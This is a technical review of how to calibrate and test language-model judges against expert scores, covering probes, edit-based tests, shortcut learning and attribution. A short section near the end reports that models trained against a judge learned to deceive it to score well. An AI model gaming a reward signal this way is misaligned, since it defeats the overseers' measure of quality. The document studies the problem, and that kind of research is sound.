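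$$\text{Var}(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(s\mid r)\big]+\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[s\mid r]\big)$$

The digit probabilities after one chain of thought show only the spread that remains for that chain. They leave out how much the score would change if the judge had reasoned differently. Ni and colleagues instead asked for an estimate of how other people would answer, so the model could consider several points of view in one chain before giving a single number.

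Sampling many answers doesn't solve the problem by itself. Ni and colleagues asked models ten times for the most likely human answer and used the answer frequencies to predict human variance. In 95% of comparisons, this worked worse than asking the model to state the share of people directly. One reason is that a model that can tell that 60% of people would say yes should answer "yes" all ten times, since that is the most likely answer.

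Developers can also adjust an existing judge's probabilities to fit human scores. In *Quantitative LLM Judges*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) leave the judge unchanged and train a small regression model that turns the judge's explanation and its probability for each score into new probabilities. The method is meant to predict human scores better, but because it uses log loss, it could also widen a spread that is too narrow, provided the training scores contain the missing variation.

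### Predicting errors from activations

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, used a linear probe to estimate how likely an LLM judge's verdict is to be right. The judge wrote out its reasoning and chose between two answers. The researchers recorded its activations at the last token and trained the probe to predict 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, using the Brier score as the loss. Activations from the middle of the network worked best.

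The probes were fitted on two collections, one of answers that are objectively correct or incorrect and one of human preferences, then tested on unfamiliar data from JudgeBench and RewardBench. The judges included ordinary language models and models trained specifically to judge. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for Llama 70B, one of the ordinary models.

| Source of confidence | Correctness | Preferences | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
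|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the judge | 0.131 | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Agreement among ten verdicts | 0.208 | 0.226 | 0.243 | 0.052 |
| Probe | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

The probe was far better calibrated on data like its training data, and it needed one verdict instead of ten. It also did better on JudgeBench, but it did worse than stated confidence on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the probe is cautious, while RewardBench is easy enough that an overconfident judge is usually right. The probe may have learned roughly how often the judge was right on harder material and applied that rate to RewardBench, where the judge was right more often.

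Much of the probe's improvement in calibration on JudgeBench seems to come from lowering the judge's confidence to a more realistic level. The probe nearly halved the calibration error, but its AUROC for telling Llama 70B's right verdicts from its wrong ones was 58.1%, about the same as the 58.0% for stated confidence. Across seven judges, the probe's AUROC ranged from 52% to 71%.

The method also needs verdicts already marked as right or wrong, and Radharapu and colleagues say it doesn't work in domains without them. For LMCA, a researcher could fit a probe to predict how far the judge's score will be from the expert's. The probe would then estimate the chance that the judge disagrees with Cooper, whether because the judge misread the critique, Cooper misread it, or reasonable people differ about it.

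Two examples in LMCA show why a model's error needs to be estimated separately from the experts' disagreement. On the failing Aunt Dahlia critique, the experts agreed and Claude Opus 4 was badly wrong, so good estimates would show high error and low disagreement. On the critique about money and freedom, an ideal model of the experts would predict with high confidence that their scores would be far apart.

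On objective questions, the probe by Radharapu and colleagues reflects only the judge's errors. On human preferences, it mixes those errors with disagreement among people, because even an excellent judge will often fail to match one person's choice when people are evenly divided. Improving estimates of either error or disagreement may not improve estimates of the other. Ni and colleagues cite a finding by Yoon and colleagues (2025) that models became better calibrated about their own answers after the same style of reasoning training that harmed predictions on items where people disagree.

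### Recording what a single score leaves out

Dataset designers could avoid much of this guesswork by collecting more than one number. The most expensive way is to ask many people. For ChaosNLI, researchers collected 100 labels for each of about 1,500 pairs of sentences. Annotators chose whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Jiang and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, in which two or three people each use a slider to rate how likely the second sentence is to be true.

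To compare the 100 labels with the slider ratings, they averaged the labels, counting "supports" as 1, "neither" as 0.2 and "contradicts" as 0. A pair with 50 labels of "supports" and 50 of "neither" gets 0.6. These averages correlated at 0.70 with the slider ratings, so a few people's probabilities captured a good deal of the information in 100 labels. Training RoBERTa-large on slider ratings as well brought its probabilities slightly closer to the shares of the 100 annotators who chose each label, reducing the average gap from 16.1 to 15.0 points.

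Slider ratings also distinguish items that share a label. In a set of indirect answers to yes-or-no questions, "Should be!" (in reply to "Are you in on Monday?") and "I might have to" (in reply to "Would you have to work weekends?") both had the label "probably yes", but their slider ratings were 0.9 and 0.7.

A slider works well for a yes-or-no question because the number can express the rater's probability that the answer is yes. A probability of 0.5 doesn't always mean the rater doubts the rating. Given "A child is playing", a rater can be entirely confident that 0.5 is the right probability for "The child is a girl". For a graded quality such as the strength of a critique, 0.5 means moderately strong, so a rater needs a second number or a range to express doubt.

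Gaudeau (2025), in *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring*, proposes attaching a confidence to the average of several raters' essay grades. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the grades and $\sigma^2_{\max}$ is the largest variance possible, the confidence is

$$C=\frac{\sigma^2_{\max}-\sigma^2}{\sigma^2_{\max}}$$

With three raters and grades from 1 to 5, the variance is largest, at about 3.6, when two raters choose one end of the scale and the third chooses the other. Grades of 3, 3 and 3 give a confidence of 1, while grades of 1, 3 and 5, which have the same average, give 0.25. Gaudeau plans to train models with a separate output for each rater, calculate confidence from those outputs in the same way, and compare it with the raters' actual disagreement, but there are no results so far. The formula measures only disagreement between raters, not how sure each rater was.

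### Testing a judge against an expert's doubt

The table sets out which kind of uncertainty each result concerns.

| Study | What the models learned from | What their uncertainty was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Annotators' comparisons and scores | Rater disagreement |
| Falk and Lapesa | Majority labels or annotators' shares | Rater disagreement |
| Ni and colleagues | No task labels, except for the two encoders | Rater disagreement |
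| Wang and colleagues | No training by the researchers | Average votes, which mix disagreement with the judge's errors |
| Radharapu and colleagues | Probe fitted to right and wrong verdicts | The judge's errors, mixed with disagreement for preferences |
| Jiang and colleagues | Category labels, some with slider ratings | Raters' stated probabilities |

None of these studies compares the spread of scores from a model trained on single scores with how sure the raters were of those scores. Jiang and colleagues come closest. They trained RoBERTa-large only on category labels, and the ratings implied by its probabilities differed from people's slider ratings by 23.6 points on average, compared with 47.9 for an untrained classifier. But people used the sliders to rate how likely a sentence was to be true, not how sure they were of their ratings. Falk and Lapesa recommend that future datasets record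 each annotator's confidence for each item.

LMCA already has some of the data needed to test whether the judge's spread of scores matches experts' disagreement. Four people independently rated the same 52 critiques before discussing them. Researchers could hold those critiques out of training and compare the judge's spread with the spread of the four initial ratings. They should compare critiques with similar average scores, because the bell-curve target also affects the judge's spread. They could then repeat the comparison with the ratings given after discussion, when many misreadings had been corrected. With only 52 critiques, the result would be imprecise. For example, an observed correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.53.

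Testing whether the judge's spread matches Cooper's doubt would require new ratings. Cooper could give each new critique a score and a range that she thinks has an 80% chance of containing the score she would give after careful reconsideration. Later, she could rate the critiques again without seeing her first scores, to check whether her ranges were realistic. If the judge's spread were wider where her range was wider, even among critiques with similar scores on which the judge was equally accurate, then the judge would have learned something about her doubt that was not explicit in its training labels.

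## Changing the text to see what moves the score

Researchers can also test what a score depends on by editing a text and having the model score it again. They don't need the model's activations or its stated reasons, so the method works even on a model that outputs only a score.

They need two kinds of edit. One changes the surface of the text but keeps the reason for the expert's score, so the score should hold. The other changes the reason but keeps the surface, so the score should move. Take an invented position, that banning cars from city centres helps shops, because sales in three cities rose within a year of a ban. Here are three versions of a critique:

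- **Original:** All three cities opened new tram lines in the month of the ban, so the trams could explain the rise in sales.
- **Surface changed:** Trams may be what lifted sales, since new lines started running in each of the three cities the month the bans began.
- **Reason changed:** All three cities opened new tram lines five years after the ban, so the trams could explain the rise in sales.

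An expert should give the first two about the same score and the third a much lower one, because trams that opened after five years can't have raised sales in the first year.

A judge can pass the first test perfectly by giving every critique 0.7, scoring by length, or giving high scores to anything that sounds like a rival explanation. None of these judges would detect that the third version fails. The LMCA judge's tests with paraphrases and Mandarin translations were all of the first kind, and even untrained Qwen did well on the paraphrases.

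Passing the second test isn't enough either, since a judge might mark down critiques that contain "five years after". To rule this out, a researcher can change the position so that sales rose only in the sixth year. The late trams are then the better explanation, and the judge should reverse its preference.

### A near-human score that fell to chance

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) used this kind of reversal to test BERT, an early encoder. In the task, the model reads a claim and a reason and chooses which of two extra premises, called warrants, connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all of them do.

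BERT learned from 1,210 items labelled with the right warrant, not from expert scores. Its best run reached 77%, while people without training in the task averaged 80%. Niven and Kao were suspicious because the items require knowledge of the world that nobody had given BERT. They found that the word "not" appeared in only one of the two warrants in 64% of items, and that choosing that warrant was right in 61% of those. Other common words gave weaker hints.

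They then hid parts of each item. Without the claim and the reason, no argument is left to complete, so a model that relied on the argument should do no better than chance.

| What BERT could read | Best run | Average run |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 77% | 67% |
| Reason and warrants | 75% | 60% |
| Claim and warrants | 73% | 53% |
| Warrants only | 71% | 66% |
| Claim, reason and warrants, on the balanced test | 53% | 50% |

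Niven and Kao built the balanced test by adding a second copy of every item, with the claim negated and the right answer switched. For example, when the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the warrant that connects the reason to the claim is that all other search engines redirect to Google. A model that looks only at the warrants picks the same one for both copies and gets exactly one right, which is chance accuracy, and BERT's accuracy fell to that level on the balanced test.

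Niven and Kao concluded that cues explained all of BERT's success. They attributed four of the last six points of its best run to cues in the reasons and two to cues in the claims. This breakdown is imprecise because it relies on differences between best runs, and adding the reason or the claim to the warrants lowered BERT's average score. The balanced test is much better evidence. *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models* (2021) searched ten datasets for similar cues and found the weakest in the balanced version of this one.

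A model can learn a shortcut from only a few labels. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda, 2022) trained RoBERTa, another encoder, on just 16 examples per label to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The doctor advised the president" follows from "The president was advised by the doctor", but not from "The president advised the doctor", although all three sentences use nearly the same words. RoBERTa was right 98.7% of the time when shared words pointed to the right answer and 7.4% of the time when they pointed to the wrong one. Guessing would have given 50%. A few hundred ratings are therefore easily enough for a model to learn a shortcut, if pretraining has made that shortcut easy to learn.

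### How later models fare

Models have improved much on the warrant task, though their scores are hard to compare. In *Towards LogiGLUE*, Luo, Kumbhar and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-T5 on what seems to be the balanced version, since their training set is exactly twice the size of the original. Flan-T5 scored 72%, or 77% when also trained on nine other reasoning datasets. But Niven and Kao had warned that a model trained on balanced items can beat chance by learning which claim words go with which warrant words, so these scores may not reflect comprehension.

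Prompted models give more reliable evidence because they haven't trained on the dataset's quirks. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested two prompted models, from 2024 and 2025, on the original version. It reports macro-F1, which is close to accuracy when a task has two equally common answers. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.87 without examples and 0.91 with four, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.85 and 0.88. People with training in reasoning averaged 91% accuracy in the original study.

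Always choosing "not" would help a model very little here, since it is right on only 52% of the test items that contain the cue. The dataset has been public since 2018, so the models may have seen some answers in pretraining. These scores also don't show how the models would do on the balanced version. Still, word cues alone seem unlikely to explain a prompted model's score of 0.87. BERT's failure shows that near-human accuracy can come from a shortcut, but it doesn't show that language models in general can't follow arguments.

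Another test changes the right answer by adding a single argument. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) uses chains in which each argument attacks the one before it. The second argument defeats the first, but adding a third defeats the second, so the first stands again. The first argument stands whenever the chain has an odd number of arguments. GPT-4o tended to accept the first argument whatever the chain's length, so it did fairly well on odd chains and badly on even chains of four or more. This habit would have looked like reasoning if the test had used only odd chains. o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, got every chain right. Both models date from 2024, and neither had trained on expert scores for this task.

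### Editing essays one quality at a time

Essay scorers trained on human scores allow a closer comparison with the LMCA judge. In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) identified three qualities that five scoring rubrics for English tests all reward: accuracy, complexity of language, and organization. They then edited essays to change mainly one of these at a time. To reduce accuracy, they misspelled words, broke subject-verb agreement, or swapped words around. They used GPT-4 Turbo to correct errors or to make the language simpler or more complex. To damage organization, they shuffled the sentences within each paragraph or across the whole essay.

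The researchers fine-tuned three encoders, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on essays with a single overall score. They also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 by prompting, and fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 on human scores. The encoders responded to errors and complexity but had trouble with organization. Shuffling the sentences leaves each one almost as good as before, so if a scorer in effect adds up sentence quality, its score will hardly change. The larger models responded to all three qualities, and their written feedback also changed with the edits.

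The prompted models nevertheless agreed less well with the human scores than the encoders did. A developer who chose a scorer by agreement alone would have picked one whose scores barely depended on whether an essay was in order. Good essays tend to have both good sentences and good organization, so the encoders lost little agreement on ordinary essays by giving organization so little weight.

When given examples in the prompt or fine-tuned, the larger models could agree closely with human scores and still be sensitive to all three qualities. This is some of the best evidence that training on single scores needn't produce a shortcut. It also fits the idea that training selects from what a model can already do, since the encoders and GPT-3.5 came to rely on different things when trained on human scores.

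The study measures each effect as the average change in the score $s$ when an edit turns essay $x_i$ into $x_i'$:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[s(x_i')-s(x_i)\big]$$

A rubric shows which way an edit should move the score, but not how far. To measure that, human raters have to score the edited essays too, without seeing the originals. If shuffling lowers the raters' scores by 0.8 points on average and the model's by 0.2, the model is a quarter as sensitive to organization as the raters are. The same model would match raters whose scores fell by only 0.2. A scorer that reacts strongly to every flaw the rubric lists could therefore be further from the experts than one that ignores the flaws they tend not to penalize.

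The essays that Huang and colleagues damaged one criterion at a time would suit this comparison.

### An audit of models that answer in one pass

The LMCA judge reads a critique once and gives probabilities for ten digits. Typed decision models, a new kind of language model, work similarly. A developer supplies a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer without writing anything. Delaunay (2026) audited seven open-weight typed decision models, with 0.4 to 27 billion parameters, in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* The audit tested the models as published, without training them on expert scores, on five benchmarks of 300 items each.

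Some tests change only how a developer asks the question, so the answers should stay the same. Delaunay asked a multiple-choice question and a true-or-false question about the same text, first separately and then in one request. Four of the models changed at most 0.4% of their answers. Nimble-9B changed 15.2% of its multiple-choice answers, while Clef-Flash-9B and Clef-27B changed 9.2% and 13.7% of their true-or-false answers. Adding an irrelevant question, whether the text was in English, had little effect on any model, so the changes probably came from the content of the second question and not the longer prompt.

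This matters for anyone who wants a judge to rate centrality, strength and correctness. If one request contains all three questions, the strength rating may depend partly on the centrality question. Asking each question in a separate request avoids this problem.

Small changes of wording can also matter because they change what the question means. Delaunay used invented notes about emergency patients, divided equally into those who needed immediate resuscitation, urgent cases and non-urgent cases. When the question was whether a patient needed "immediate care", most of the larger models also answered yes for nearly all the urgent patients, which counted as wrong. Explicitly excluding urgent cases from the question removed those errors and raised the accuracy of one model, d1-3B, from 71% to 97%. The errors apparently came from a reasonable reading of the question that its author hadn't intended,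 much as many of the early disagreements between LMCA's raters came from different readings.

#### A confidence score that adds nothing

Along with the probabilities, the software that ran these models returned a number called "confidence". Delaunay found that it contained no separate estimate of uncertainty. With $K$ possible answers, it was

$$c=\frac{p_{\max}-1/K}{1-1/K}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, this gives 0.844. An earlier release of the same software used a different formula, which gives 0.632 for the same probabilities. A user could have seen a model's confidence rise by 21 points after an update that changed nothing about the model.

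The reported confidence can also mislead when someone merges answers. If a model gives "follows" 0.40, "contradicts" 0.30 and "neither" 0.30, the probability that the sentence doesn't follow is 0.60. The software reports a confidence of 0.10 because it rescales only the top probability, 0.40. That rescaled number doesn't help a developer who needs to know how sure an expert would be.

#### Better calibration without better reading

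Delaunay then adjusted the probabilities by temperature scaling, which fits a single number $T$ to items with known answers:

$$p_k'=\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Setting $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With $T=2$, 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. The table shows the expected calibration error before and after scaling on three of the benchmarks: ordinary sentence pairs, pairs whose shared words or structure invite a wrong answer, and the emergency notes. Gemma and Qwen are general language models that Delaunay included for comparison.

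| Model and benchmark | Accuracy before scaling | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B, misleading pairs | 68% | 0.189 | 0.037 |
| Laya-421M, misleading pairs | 74% | 0.178 | 0.098 |
| Clef-Flash-9B, misleading pairs | 92% | 0.075 | 0.017 |
| Tev1-4B, emergency notes | 98% | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Gemma4-8B, ordinary pairs | 69% | 0.286 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, stated probabilities, ordinary pairs | 91% | 0.093 | 0.144 |

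Scaling usually helped a lot. It failed for Qwen because Qwen wrote its probabilities out and used only a few round values.

The two smallest models, Tev1-0.8B and Laya-421M, usually failed on one kind of misleading pair. For example, "If the doctor resigned, the president wept" contains the words "the doctor resigned", but doesn't say that the doctor resigned. The two models were right on only 16% to 21% of such pairs, although Laya-421M was the most accurate model on ordinary pairs, at 96%. All the decision models with at least 3 billion parameters did well on the misleading pairs. After scaling, Tev1-0.8B was nearly as well calibrated as Clef-Flash-9B, even though scaling had not improved its handling of conditional sentences. A model can therefore rely on a shortcut and still be well calibrated, as long as its probabilities account for how often the shortcut fails.

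### Finding the words behind an answer

Researchers can also delete words to calculate how much each one contributed to the model's answer, a method called attribution. The simplest version, leave-one-out, deletes one word at a time and records how far the probability of that answer falls.

Checking attribution methods requires knowing the true reason for an answer, so Delaunay built known reasons into the task. The model read a routine medical note, such as one about mild sunburn, that contained an odd code word like "saffron", and was instructed to treat any note with that word as an emergency. Some rules required either of two code words, and others required both. The two smallest models often ignored these rules, while the larger ones followed them in 85% to 96% of cases. Delaunay tested the methods only on answers where the model had followed the rule.

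When a single code word triggered the rule, leave-one-out nearly always identified it. When either of two code words could trigger the rule, only 64% of the words leave-one-out ranked highest were code words. Deleting one of the two has almost no effect because the other still triggers the rule, so both look unimportant.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by also considering what a word adds when other words are missing. Let $v$ be the probability of the model's answer given the words that remain. For two words A and B, the Shapley value of A averages its effect without B and its effect with B:

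$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\big[v(A)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(AB)-v(B)\big]$$

With more words, the Shapley value averages a word's effect on the score over every order of adding the words to an empty text. A note of 30 words has about a billion subsets, so Delaunay used KernelSHAP, an approximation that tries at most 512 of them.

The table gives two invented cases. Its last column is the interaction, $v(AB)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\varnothing)$, which shows whether the words' combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

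| Rule | Neither word | One word | Both words | Leave-one-out, each word | Shapley, each word | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.49 | −0.96 |
| Both words are necessary | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.49 | +0.98 |

Leave-one-out misses both code words when either one is enough. Shapley values find both words, but the values are the same whether either word is enough or both are needed. Only the sign of the interaction between the words distinguishes these two rules. In Delaunay's tests, when any one of several code words was enough, 97% to 99% of the words that Shapley methods ranked highest were code words. Once the two code words were known, the sign of their interaction was correct in at least 98% of cases.

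Redundant cues are especially hard to see when the probability is close to 1. Removing one of two strong cues might lower the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss of evidence, but the probability would only fall from 0.989 to 0.943. One note in the audit described a patient with a drooping face and slurred speech, both signs of a stroke, and the model gave a 98.7% probability of an emergency. Deleting any single word changed this by less than one percentage point. Leave-one-out ranked "droop" highly but also put "glasses" and "arrived" among its top five words. Shapley values calculated from log-odds put "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" first.

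Log-odds don't always work better than probabilities. Using them raised the share of cases in which Delaunay recovered both the right pair and the right rule from 88% to 98% when either of two words was enough, but lowered it from 100% to 91% when both words were necessary. The drop occurred because tiny changes in probabilities near 0 become large changes in log-odds.

The same problem affects edits of whole reasons. If a critique makes two objections and either one alone refutes the position, breaking one should barely change a judge's score or an expert's. A researcher who breaks only one might conclude that the judge ignores it. To find out whether it does, the researcher has to break each objection separately, then both together, and have the expert rate every version.

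Attribution to single words is also less useful for arguments than for code words. In the Aunt Dahlia critiques, what matters is whether the critic attacks the premise that contains the moral claim. That depends on how the critique relates to the position, so no single word in the critique can show it. A list of important words might include "believes" and "true" whether or not the judge understood the point.

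### Texts written to please a judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that language models trained against a judge can learn to score well by deceiving judges. Their judges had learned from another language model's scores, not from experts. How closely a judge matched those scores on ordinary answers did not reliably predict how well it worked as a reward model.

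Training against a judge rewards any text with the features the judge relies on, whether or not the expert's reasons still apply, so it tends to find texts that have those features when the reasons don't apply. Expert scores wouldn't obviously prevent this, because they cover only the texts that experts happened to rate. High agreement on ordinary critiques is therefore weak evidence of how well the LMCA judge would work as a reward model. Researchers' edits test for the same problem less severely, and only for weaknesses the researchers think of. Developers who use such a judge in training would need experts to rate some of the resulting texts.

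### What else an edit changes

Edits often change more than the researcher intends. Wang, Hu and Zhao checked their edits with seven measures, such as sentence length and error density, and found that correcting errors barely changed the complexity of the language. But in an example essay they print, the more complex and the simpler versions both lost their paragraph breaks, which could affect a score for organization. The problem is subtler in the tram critique, where the edit that breaks the reasoning also makes the critique sound careless, and a judge might mark it down for that.

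Some edits also produce text that nobody would write. An essay with its sentences in random order, or a medical note with half its words missing, is unlike anything in the model's training data, so its score may be weak evidence of how the model scores real texts. Asking a language model for a fluent rewrite avoids broken text but gives less control over what changes. For arguments, short edits by hand are probably best, with an expert scoring both versions without knowing which is the original.

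Even a perfect set of edits may not show whether a judge reasons as the expert does. Suppose a judge lowers its score for the late trams by as much as the expert does, and raises it again when sales rise in the sixth year. It must be sensitive to the order of events. But the expert may have imagined the three cities without trams and asked whether sales would still have risen, while the judge compared two dates. More varied edits could distinguish these two ways of reasoning where they lead to different scores. If they always lead to the same score, Hoffman's point about clinicians also applies to the edited texts, and no further edits will show which one the judge used.
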